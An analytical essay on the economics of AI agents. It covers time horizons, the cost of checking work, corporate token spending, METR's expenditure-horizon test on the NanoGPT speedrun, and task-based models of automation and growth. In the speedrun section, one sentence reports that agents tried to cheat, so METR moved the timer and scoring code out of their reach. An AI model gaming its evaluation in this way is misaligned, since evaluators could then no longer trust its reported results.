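Free checking is realistic only where a program can test the result. If a person has to check every attempt, and checking takes 30% as long as doing the task, each attempt costs $41 per hour of task length instead of $5. The break-even length then falls from 73 hours to 25. It would be no more than 28 hours even if the agent were free, because the checker's time is almost all of the cost.

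If nobody can recognise failures, trying again doesn't help, so the first attempt has to be right. METR (2026) noted that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because errors matter a lot and are hard to find. With a 16-hour horizon and a constant failure rate, an agent would reach 98% only on tasks of up to 28 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of up to 14 minutes, whatever its price.

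METR also warned that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work a firm can automate. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take a person longer to fix.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Several results suggest that success rates fall more gradually with task length than the constant-failure-rate model predicts. Under that model, an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, that would be 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27 minutes. The success rate therefore starts to fall much earlier than the model predicts, and then falls more slowly.

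OpenAI's October figures for its own researchers show the same pattern in real work. Success was 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks twice as long, where a constant failure rate would imply about 21%. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes doesn't fit a constant rate either, since a 30-minute task gives the agent 15 times as long to go wrong as a 2-minute one. According to *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, Opus 4.5's success falls with task length about as slowly as that of METR's human professionals, though the trend across models is noisy.

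One possible reason is that agents make most of their mistakes early, or get better at correcting them as they learn about a task. Another is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so the average can decline gradually even if the agent's chance of failing on a particular task hardly changes.

The difference matters for a firm that plans to retry failed tasks. If every task had an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt, five attempts would solve 97% of them. If only a third of tasks behave like that, as in METR's results for GPT-5, and the rest are split evenly between tasks the agent always solves and tasks it never solves, five attempts solve 66%, and the firm pays for five failures on every task the agent can't solve. It would do better to give the work to a person after one or two failed attempts.

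The table below compares three curves for an agent with a 16-hour horizon. In the second, the failure rate falls as the agent gets further into the task, so the probability of success is 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^0.7), with 0.7 chosen for illustration. The third is METR's logistic curve with the slope implied by Opus 4.5's two horizons.

| | Break-even length, free checks | The same, agent ten times cheaper | Break-even length, checks take 30% of human time | Length at 99% success |
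|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 73 hours | 127 hours | 25 hours | 14 minutes |
| Declining failure rate | 141 hours | 307 hours | 30 hours | 2 minutes |
| METR's curve | 3,600 hours | 200,000 hours | 50 hours | 21 seconds |

These break-even lengths also apply to a firm that tries the agent once and gives failed tasks to a person, because the break-even success rate is (*a* + *r*)/*w* in both cases.

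When checking is free, the choice of curve changes the answer greatly. The 3,600 hours is not a reliable estimate, because METR's older task set contained nothing longer than 30 hours. But the figure shows that the sharp limit at 73 hours and the conclusion that price cuts barely matter both come from assuming a constant failure rate. Once a person has to check the work, the three curves give answers within a factor of two of each other, and the cost of checking matters more than the shape of the curve. The gentler curves are worse for a firm that needs 99% success, because they imply more failures on short tasks.

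### Bigger bills

In spring 2026, several large companies found they were spending far more on AI than planned. Uber had encouraged its engineers to use the programming agent Claude Code, with leaderboards for the heaviest users. According to Au's *Does AI save costs?*, adoption rose from 32% to 84% within a few months, and by April the company had used up its AI budget for the year. Bloomberg reported that Uber then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee for each tool (cited in 江瀚视野, *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？*, 2026). Microsoft cancelled most of its internal Claude Code licences and moved engineers to its own tool.

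A company's AI bill is the number of results it buys multiplied by the cost of each, so a higher bill doesn't mean AI has become less competitive. Au reports that Uber's engineers were each using $500 to $2,000 worth of tokens a month. At Ord's price of $120 an hour, a month of an engineer's time costs about $19,000, and the tokens would pay for themselves if they saved each engineer 4 to 17 hours a month. Uber may have set its budget before it knew how many people would use the tool.

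Spending on AI can grow even as prices fall. Peter Walker's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* reports that customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, used half a trillion tokens a week in January 2025 and 164 trillion in late September 2026. The average price of a million tokens fell from $0.77 to $0.14, so weekly spending rose about 60-fold, from about $385,000 to $23 million. Part of the fall in price came from customers moving simple work to cheaper models, so it doesn't measure how the price of the same quality changed. Higher spending on one marketplace also doesn't show how much the average company spends.

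Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, said that for his team, "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees" (Landymore, *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It'd Cost Them*). His team works on deep learning, so its computing bill may include experiments that it would run with or without agents. Even if agents account for the whole bill, comparing it with salaries doesn't show whether they raise or lower the cost per result. A team that adds computing costs of twice its salaries and produces five times as much has cut its cost per result by 40%.

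Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would be alarmed if an engineer earning $500,000 did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *What Is AI Tokenomics?*. Nvidia sells the chips that process those tokens. An engineer at that salary who used $250,000 worth of tokens would have to produce 50% more to justify the cost, counting only salary and tokens.

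Whether heavy AI use pays depends on how much ordinary use costs. InternetUA's *Мільйони доларів за токени* (2026) reports data from the software company Jellyfish suggesting that the heaviest users among programmers are twice as productive but use ten times the resources. If an ordinary user's tokens cost $200 a month and the programmer's time costs $19,200, tenfold use with doubled output cuts the cost per unit of output by 45%. If ordinary use costs $3,000 a month, the same change raises it by 11%. The break-even point is $2,400 a month for ordinary use. The calculation assumes that the tokens cause the extra output, but programmers who are already more productive may just use more tokens.

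Mills (2026), in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, reports that by August, Uber's weekly requests to agents had grown 9.4-fold since February, while total spending had been stable since April. With the same model, the cost of 1,000 requests was 34% below its April peak. Uber sent small tasks to cheaper models, limited the length of sessions, and showed engineers the running cost. It also stored each session's context for an hour instead of five minutes, because engineers often left sessions idle for more than five minutes.

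These savings are per request, and an agent may need one request or fifty to finish a task. Agents now submit more than 70% of Uber's code changes, but more code doesn't necessarily mean a better product. In May, PYMNTS's *Token Shock Hits Silicon Valley's Biggest Spenders* (2026) quoted Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, on the connection between AI use and useful new features: "That link is not there yet." Uber's August figures don't establish a link either.

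Some managers have tried to count finished work instead. In *Our AI agent experience*, Joe Mohen and Robert Cohen (2026) describe a company that needed a new website, for which an agency quoted $60,000. Three employees with no experience of building websites made one in three days, using a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens. At $120 an hour, their time would add about $8,600, for a total of roughly $9,000. This is one success chosen by two executives who argue for more AI spending, and an agency's quote includes its profit. But if their account is typical, halving the price of tokens would reduce the cost of a project like this by only a few per cent.

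## The NanoGPT speedrun: where human effort becomes the better buy

Unlike building a website, making a program faster has no clear end point. A firm paying for this work has to decide when to stop and whether to use a person or an agent. Agents tend to find the first improvements more cheaply than people but then stop finding new ones. In July 2026, METR proposed measuring the budget at which a person and an agent are equally good value, and tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest.

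Contestants write code that trains a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The record goes to the code that reaches a fixed accuracy at predicting text in the least time. In an earlier analysis, METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

The contest suits a cost comparison because the result is a single number, a test run takes less than two minutes, and the code for every record is public, so researchers can estimate the work behind each one. Developers of much larger models, such as Kimi K2, have adopted Muon, a training method that a contestant invented, but other techniques from the contest may work only on a model this small.

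### What people charge for 1%

To estimate the cost of human effort, METR interviewed two people who had set about 30% of the records. They recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record. The model's estimates were lower than the contributors' own, so METR corrected for the difference and got about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounds to $2,500.

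Before record 19, the price was only about $200 per 1%, because contestants mostly applied techniques that other researchers had already published. The price has been surprisingly stable since then. The two contributors said good ideas were getting harder to find, but their tools and intuition had improved.

The true price is probably higher than $2,500. The estimate leaves out the published research that contestants drew on and the roughly 500 hours that one of the two contributors spent over the year thinking and talking about the contest in general. Spread over that person's 18 records, those hours add about 28 to each, more than the 24 that the two reported for an average record. Computing for the contributors' experiments cost roughly $300 per record, compared with $3,600 for labour.

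### Two curves that cross

METR compares what a person and an agent achieve with the same budget. The person's improvement rises by 1% for every $2,500 spent, while the agent's rises steeply at first and then flattens. The *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. Above it, the person is the better buy. Unlike the time horizon, this measure counts everything an agent spends, including the cost of its experiments.

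METR ran six AI models, each with a budget of about $10,000, 32 H100 chips and up to five days. The models started from record 78, a version from March 2026 that trains in about 86 seconds. In earlier runs that started from a 2024 version, some models had used improvements they remembered from their training data. METR also kept the timer and the scoring code out of the agents' reach, because agents had tried to cheat.

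Training times vary at random, so METR repeated the runs that seemed to show progress at least 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, and their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and had a horizon of $2,300. Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster and had the highest horizon.

METR also calculated the horizons for human prices of $1,000 and $10,000 per 1%. Together, the three results for GPT-5.5 give three points on its curve:

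| GPT-5.5's spending | Speedup | Cost of the same speedup from people, at $2,500 per 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $160 | 0.16% | $400 |
| $2,300 | 0.92% | $2,300 |
| $9,400 | 0.94% | $2,350 |

The last $7,100 of spending brought almost no improvement, which also makes the horizon depend heavily on what human effort costs. If people cost $5,000 per 1%, GPT-5.5's horizon would double to about $4,700, though the agent would have achieved hardly anything more. If they cost $1,000, it would drop to $160.

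Some of the agents' work was also of little use. The contest's maintainer would accept only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. Most of the agents' ideas were small changes to settings, and some worked only for this exact target, such as freezing part of the model when it was almost accurate enough. It would have cost $2,250 for people to produce the acceptable part of Opus 4.8's speedup, about 0.9%. METR puts all the human work on the contest up to April 2026 at about $250,000.

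Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. If the same was true of Opus 4.8's run, its tokens cost between $1,000 and $3,000, less than the $3,750 that people would have charged for a 1.5% speedup. The experiments were expensive because the agent tested far more ideas than a person would. METR attributes the extra testing partly to its own setup, which gave agents constant access to the chips.

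### Why running an agent twice doesn't double the gain

Even if an agent beats a person on a $1,000 budget, running it twice won't double the benefit. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains why by comparing research to picking apples with a robot that costs less than a person but can reach only the lower branches. A second run sends the robot back to branches it has already picked.

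Let *s* be the share of apples within the robot's reach, *H* and *A* the spending on the person and the robot, and *h* and *a* the rates at which a given amount of spending on each finds unpicked apples. Then

share of apples left = *s* × e^(−*hH* − *aA*) + (1 − *s*) × e^(−*hH*)

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only the person can reach. Suppose the robot can reach 30% of the apples and, for the same money, finds those ten times as fast as the person (*a* = 1 and *h* = 0.1, with spending in thousands of dollars):

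| Spending | Picked by robot alone | Picked by person alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $3,000 | 29% | 26% |
| $3,400 | 29% | 29% |
| $6,800 | 30% | 49% |

The expenditure horizon is about $3,400. Spending another $3,400 on the robot adds one percentage point, while spending it on the person adds about 20.

The best plan is to start with the robot and switch to the person well before the horizon. The best time to switch is when spending another dollar on either would get the same number of apples picked, which happens after $1,350. By then the robot has picked 22% of the apples. The person would have needed about $2,510 to pick that many, so the firm has saved $1,160. METR calls this the cost saving and considers it a somewhat better measure of an agent's economic value, but harder to estimate. If the firm kept using the robot up to the horizon, it would save nothing, because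 the person would have picked as many apples for the same money.

A cheaper agent can therefore be worth much more without having a much longer horizon. If the robot cost half as much to run, the saving would rise from $1,160 to about $2,000, but the horizon would grow by only about $130. Similarly, METR expects that a more efficient setup would make its agents much cheaper without changing their horizons dramatically. Based on the three points on GPT-5.5's curve, its cost saving is between $240 and $2,200.

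According to the model, agents should also do worse where other agents have already worked. Record 78 included at least one improvement credited to an AI agent, so METR's horizons may be shorter than they would be on code that only people had improved.

### When the curves no longer cross

A new model can reach higher branches. In the example, the horizon grows faster and faster as the robot's reach approaches the top of the tree:

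| Share of apples within reach | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|
| 30% | $3,400 |
| 60% | $9,200 |
| 90% | $23,000 |
| 99% | $46,000 |
| 100% | none |

In the last row, the robot is ahead at every budget, so the curves never cross. The horizon exists only while agents' returns diminish faster than people's, and METR expects this to stop being true at some point. If it stopped being true throughout AI research, that research would count as automated under many definitions. As with time horizons, we can't predict when this will happen by extending a steady trend in the dollar figure.

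After that, a company can still compare costs. A METR (2026) review of ability measures recommends no single replacement, but points out that it is still useful to divide what a person would spend to reach a given result by what the agent spends. If a person needs $2,500 for a 1% speedup and an agent needs $250, the ratio is 10. The ratio can depend on the result chosen. On the figures above, GPT-5.5's ratio was 2.5 for a 0.16% speedup but only 0.25 for a 0.94% speedup. METR's paper on the contest also suggests measuring agents the same way as people, by the cost of another 1% speedup.

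Newer models may already have longer horizons. The Decoder notes that METR's paper does not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and that Anthropic says Opus 5 needs 26% fewer computing steps for similar performance. That saving would matter far less here than better ideas would. If experiments make up 70–90% of the cost and tokens make up the rest, using 26% fewer tokens cuts the total by only 3–8%.

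An internal Anthropic test, reported by Tom's Hardware, suggests that models are getting better at this kind of work. In the test, each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These gains are much larger than 1.5%, probably because contestants had already spent two years improving the NanoGPT code. A model that quickly finds large speedups in unoptimized code may still find little to improve in code that people have already optimized heavily.

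### People working with agents

METR tested agents only on their own, but researchers normally use them as assistants. A person who gives an agent the right tasks should do better than either could alone. In the contest, METR found four records credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. One of these agents discovered that the program had been ignoring a setting for months. It isn't clear how much the people guided the agents or how many attempts failed.

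However, METR cites its own 2025 study as evidence that people with AI can perform worse than people alone, as some radiologists did. A fair test would give AI to some researchers but not others, which is difficult to organise. If human-AI teams did beat people alone at every budget, they would have no expenditure horizon either, even if agents alone still stopped finding improvements.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

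AI companies already combine researchers and agents on a large scale, but without a comparison group. In an 11-week study between August and October 2026, METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on the company's internal index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought the true figure could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. At those rates, two years of progress at the old pace would take 8 to 18 months.

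METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this means AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But in the passages thezvi quotes, METR also says that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

Staff believed AI helped them far more than this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure from a few months earlier. METR gave these quick Slack polls very little weight. The answers could still be roughly right for individuals, because a researcher who works 12 times as fast may have to wait for experiments or spend the extra time on less valuable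 ideas.

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. It also warned that the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. Either could make the acceleration look larger than it was. But progress could speed up further if AI takes over more research tasks.

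Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking most of this. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this drawback but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR did publish some criticism. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration.

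thezvi suggests that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement, with AI developing its successors by itself, less than a year away. The apple-picking model is a reason for caution about such extrapolations. In most models of AI-assisted research, better AI makes progress permanently faster. In Cunningham and Shetty's, each new agent brings a one-time gain and then runs out of apples it can reach. If new models appear every few months, many such gains in a row look like a steady acceleration, and nobody could tell the difference from one fast year. The pace would last only as long as each new model reached enough higher branches.

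### Do experiments set the limit?

AI can produce research ideas very cheaply, but testing them still takes chips. If tokens had been free, a typical $10,000 run in METR's contest would still have cost $7,000 to $9,000. Each test in this contest takes less than two minutes, and one human contributor told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." But a developer of leading models may have to spend millions of dollars on training to find out whether a new method works at full scale, so experiments should limit research much more at a company like Anthropic.

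How much they limit it depends on how easily labour can replace experiments (their elasticity of substitution). The figures below are an illustration, not an estimate. They assume that labour and experiments start out equally important, and that computing power for experiments stays fixed:

| Elasticity | Research output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
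| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 5.3 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | no limit |

With ten times the labour, output rises by a factor of between 1.8 and 4.3, a fairly narrow range given how different the assumptions are. Anthropic's near-doubling, together with its staff's rough reports of 12-fold productivity, therefore does little to show which row is closest. At an elasticity of 0.5, the company would already have nearly all the benefit it could get from extra AI labour without more chips. At 1, another tenfold increase would more than triple output again. Anthropic's computing power isn't fixed, so experiments could become a bottleneck later than the table implies, or not at all.

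Recent models of AI research use an elasticity of this kind but don't settle the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a value of 0.61, but this is the elasticity between different research tasks, some done by AI and some by people. At that value, if AI could do half the tasks, research output could rise at most 5.9-fold, however much AI labour was available. AI labour equal to ten times the human staff would already give a 4.3-fold rise.

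Tadepalli then asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or researchers. For this to happen, AI must take over new tasks quickly enough, and the cost of running it on tasks it can already do must fall quickly enough. The second condition is harder to meet, and both hold in 49% of the model's simulations. But the model leaves out computing power for experiments, so the true chance is lower if experiments are a serious bottleneck.

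In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) include experiments among the possible bottlenecks. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents launched. A ten-point gain would make research 2.4 times as productive at 9% per point and 4 times at 15%. The estimate relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues say the true value has been rising. In a METR (2026) note, two of them add that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

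Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI models. These figures would help show which row of the table is closest to the truth. If experiments take up a growing share of the budget as AI labour gets cheaper relative to them, the elasticity is probably below one, and a shortage of chips will increasingly hold research back. If their share shrinks, companies are finding ways to replace experiments with more thinking.

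## Economy-wide gains while some tasks stay human

Just as an AI company with unlimited labour may still run short of chips for experiments, the whole economy could run short of the work that only people can do. How much this would limit total output depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another.

Economists study this with task-based models, in which firms assign each task to people or machines. In Joseph Zeira's 1998 model, firms adopt machines where wages are high enough to justify the cost. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued in 2003 that computers replace people in routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and make people more productive in other work. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* describes a later model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which machines displace people from existing tasks while innovation creates new tasks that people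 do better.

### Adding up small savings

The simplest way to estimate AI's effect on the economy is to add up what it saves on each task. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) does this with a version of Hulten's theorem, in which a small percentage saving on one task raises overall productivity by that percentage times the task's share of the economy. If a task that makes up 2% of the economy becomes 10% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.2%.

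For AI as a whole, Acemoglu multiplies three numbers:

share of tasks exposed × share worth automating × average cost saving

20% × 23% × 14.4% = 0.66%

This is the gain over ten years, so it adds less than 0.1% a year. The first number comes from Eloundou and colleagues' exposure study and the second from Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision. The third is based on experiments in which early chatbots cut labour costs by an average of 27%. Because labour makes up a little over half of all costs, the saving on total costs is 14.4%.

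All three inputs are out of date. The 23% is for vision systems that each firm builds for itself, but firms can now rent a general-purpose model. Svanberg and colleagues put the figure at 88% for systems shared across the economy, which would raise Acemoglu's total to 2.5%. On GDPval's office tasks, AI with full expert review cut costs almost in half once models had passed parity. If AI saved that much labour on all exposed tasks, the total would rise to 4.4%. AI may save less on real tasks than on test tasks, but exposure has probably grown since 2023, and doubling it would double the total.

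Other economists have used the same method with different inputs. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a whole job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) notes that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's estimate excludes AI's most important effects from the start. For instance, adding up savings on today's tasks doesn't count faster scientific research.

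Even with perfect inputs, the method would suit only small changes, because it treats each task's share of the economy as fixed. These shares can change a lot. A computer chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Halving the price of computing again would therefore be worth less to the economy now than around 2000.

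The method fails for large changes. If AI did 90% of all work for free, adding up the savings would give a gain of 90%. But most workers would also be free to do the remaining 10%, so output could rise by much more.

### When tasks depend on each other

Jones and Tonetti instead use a production formula with a constant elasticity of substitution, written σ. If all tasks are equally important and *yᵢ* is the amount of task *i* that gets done, total output is

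*Y* = [average of *yᵢ*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

When σ is below one, the exponents are negative, and the scarcest tasks largely determine the result. At σ = 0.5 the formula is simply

*Y* = 1 / (average of 1/*yᵢ*)

Suppose the economy has two tasks and does one unit of each, so that output is 1. If machines raise the first task to 10 units, output rises to 1.8. If they raise it to a million units, output is still just under 2. The second task is a weak link, a task that limits total output because the others cannot make up for it.

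Suppose there are many tasks and people do one unit of each. Machines then take over a share β of the tasks, at no cost and in unlimited amounts. The automated tasks now add almost nothing to the average, because 1 divided by a huge number is almost zero. If the displaced workers do nothing else, the other tasks stay at one unit each and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − β). If they instead spread evenly over the remaining tasks, each task gets 1/(1 − β) times as much labour, and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − β)².

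| Share of tasks automated | Output if labour stays put | Output if labour moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

Automating the first half of all tasks multiplies the economy's productivity by at most four. Going from 90% to 99% automated multiplies it by 100. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) likewise concludes that growth can't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

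The gains are smaller if tasks are harder to substitute for one another. At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, automating 90% of tasks multiplies output by 2.7 if displaced workers don't move to the remaining tasks and by 27 if they do. The real result should lie between the two. A translator would need time to retrain as an electrician, but few people would stay idle for decades while electricians' wages rose.

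Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which makes up about 2% of the US economy. If machines did all this work for free and without limit, output would rise by 2% at σ = 0.5 and by 0.9% at σ = 0.3. They also assume that all the work a person could do remotely on a computer earns a third of national income. Unlimited free AI for this work would raise output by a little under a fifth at σ = 0.3.

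That estimate holds everything else constant, so it assumes that millions of displaced office workers produce nothing. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and were as productive there as the people already doing them, labour in those tasks would double, and the same formula would give a gain of 48%. At σ = 0.5, output would double instead of rising by half. A large part of the benefit therefore depends on retraining and moving people, which probably takes much longer than installing software.

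### What automation has added since 1950

Jones and Tonetti used their model to work out how much automation contributed to US growth between 1950 and 2023. In the model, people and machines both become more productive at rates that vary from task to task, and firms move a task to machines when that becomes cheaper.

They found that the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Suppose a task costs $100 by hand, and the cost of doing it by machine falls from $110 to $100. The firm switches when the two costs are equal, so it saves nothing that day. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. If its productivity rises 3.6% a year faster than a person's and nothing else changes, the task will cost $70 after ten years and $49 after twenty.

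The same is true when the firm in the $100 example stops reviewing its AI's work. A switch brings an immediate gain only if something has delayed it past the break-even point, such as a rule requiring a driver in a car that no longer needs one.

Total factor productivity is output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it. In Jones and Tonetti's model, its growth has two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + machines' share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

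For US private business, the figures are roughly

1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

The baseline includes both the rate at which people get better at their tasks, excluding gains from education, and every other source of productivity growth. It is close to zero, so nearly all the growth came from machines improving faster than people. Jones and Tonetti suggest comparing how well today's graduates and those of 1950 could write essays or invert matrices without a computer. Today's graduates would probably not do much better.

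They then calculated what would have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. Machines would have become so cheap at this fixed set of tasks that their share of income would have fallen to almost zero, instead of rising to 42%. For industries where the calculation starts in 1987, the loss ranges from 20% of growth in computer manufacturing to 57% in motor vehicles.

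The weakest part of this work is its estimate of how many tasks machines had taken over. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list tasks that each industry has always needed and to estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, which would be almost no evidence that machines had improved faster than people. The choice of elasticity matters less. At σ = 0.1, the economy would still have lost at least 57% of its productivity growth.

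ChatGPT's estimates also show how much a forecast depends on the choice of curve:

| | 1950 | 1975 | 2000 | 2023 | 2052 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share automated | 33% | 55% | 72% | 81% | |
| Straight line | 33% | 49% | 66% | 81% | 100% |
| Constant shrinkage of what remains | 33% | 56% | 72% | 81% | 88% |

The two curves start and end at the same estimates. The second, in which machines take over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, fits the middle dates much better. It also explains how automation could continue for decades without speeding up growth. When the human share shrinks by a steady percentage each year, the model gives steady growth, even though machines take over fewer tasks each year. If machines instead took over a fixed number of tasks each year, growth would accelerate sharply as the last human tasks disappeared.

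### Growth paths

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. The economy spends part of its output on research, which improves the machines. Better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, and the extra output pays for more research.

The model was run with two sets of assumptions. In one, AI continues the pattern of US business since 1950. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

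| | AI continues the past | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people in improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Economic growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | nearly 10% by 2040 |

In the slower case, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had never accelerated. In the faster case, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income means that the model no longer describes a real economy, but growth in the model keeps accelerating up to that point. Even in this extreme case, reaching that point takes about 40 years because people still have to do the remaining tasks.

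Jones and Tonetti also varied how automation ends. In one version, machines eventually do everything and growth explodes. In another, people keep 3% of tasks forever, and growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In a third, the human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. But in the slower case, all three versions look the same for the next 75 years, so forecasters could not tell from several decades of growth statistics whether the economy was heading for explosive growth or near-stagnation.

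The model's long-run prediction is also very sensitive to its inputs. Growth explodes if the following ratio, a measure of the feedback, is above one:

(human improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / economic growth

With human improvement at 0.5%, an automation rate of 1.7%, an elasticity of 0.3 and economic growth of 3%, the ratio is 0.98. An automation rate of 1.8% would raise it to 1.02. This difference hardly affects growth in the next few decades, but it determines whether growth ever explodes. Nobody can measure automation that precisely.

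Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary, and the numbers have changed a lot. Their estimate of the income gain by 2060 fell from 19% in January 2026 to 13% in the March version. In the fast case, growth in 2040 rose from nearly 10% in the March version to 13% in a talk Jones gave in May. Growth in the slow case has stayed slow in every version.

### When automation makes the remaining work more valuable

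Tasks can also be weak links within a single job. Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) describes production in which a mistake in any one task can spoil the whole product, as a faulty O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Because the qualities of the tasks multiply, a worker who makes slightly fewer mistakes in each can be much more productive overall. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, considers it plausible that the tasks in most real jobs depend on each other.

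In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

Suppose a job has four tasks, and a worker spends two hours a day on each. The quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and two hours give a quality of 1. The day's output is worth $100 times the product of the four qualities. If a machine does two of the tasks at quality 1, the worker has four hours for each of the other two. Their quality rises to 2, and the day's output is worth $400. In reality, doubling the time rarely doubles the quality, so the example exaggerates the gain.

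The division of tasks between workers and machines can change suddenly even if machines improve gradually. Suppose a machine for each task costs $130 a day. At a quality of 0.94, automating one task or two leaves about $93 after paying for the machines, less than the $100 the worker produces alone. At 0.95, automating one task leaves $95, but automating two leaves $101, so the firm goes from automating nothing to automating half the job. Even at 0.95, an analyst who looked at each task separately would conclude that neither machine was worth buying.

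The worker can become more valuable as machines improve. Assume that the machines are free and that the firm always chooses the best arrangement:

| Machine quality | Best output with the worker | Output with machines only | Worker's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 | $100 | $300 |
| 2 | $3,200 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| 3 | $10,800 | $8,100 | $2,700 |
| 4 | $25,600 | $25,600 | $0 |

A machine of quality 1 matches a worker who divides the day among four tasks. As the machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend more time on each of the others, which raises the standard the machine has to meet. To replace the worker completely, it has to match someone who spends all day on one task, which takes a quality of 4. The worker's contribution can increase ninefold before that point and then fall to nothing, so rising pay doesn't guarantee that a job will last.

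Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation, and that exposure scores overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other. Their result is theoretical, and higher pay doesn't necessarily mean more jobs. Gans gives the example of lawyers with 90% of their work automated. They could serve more clients and give each one better advice, but if clients don't want much more legal work, firms will need fewer lawyers.

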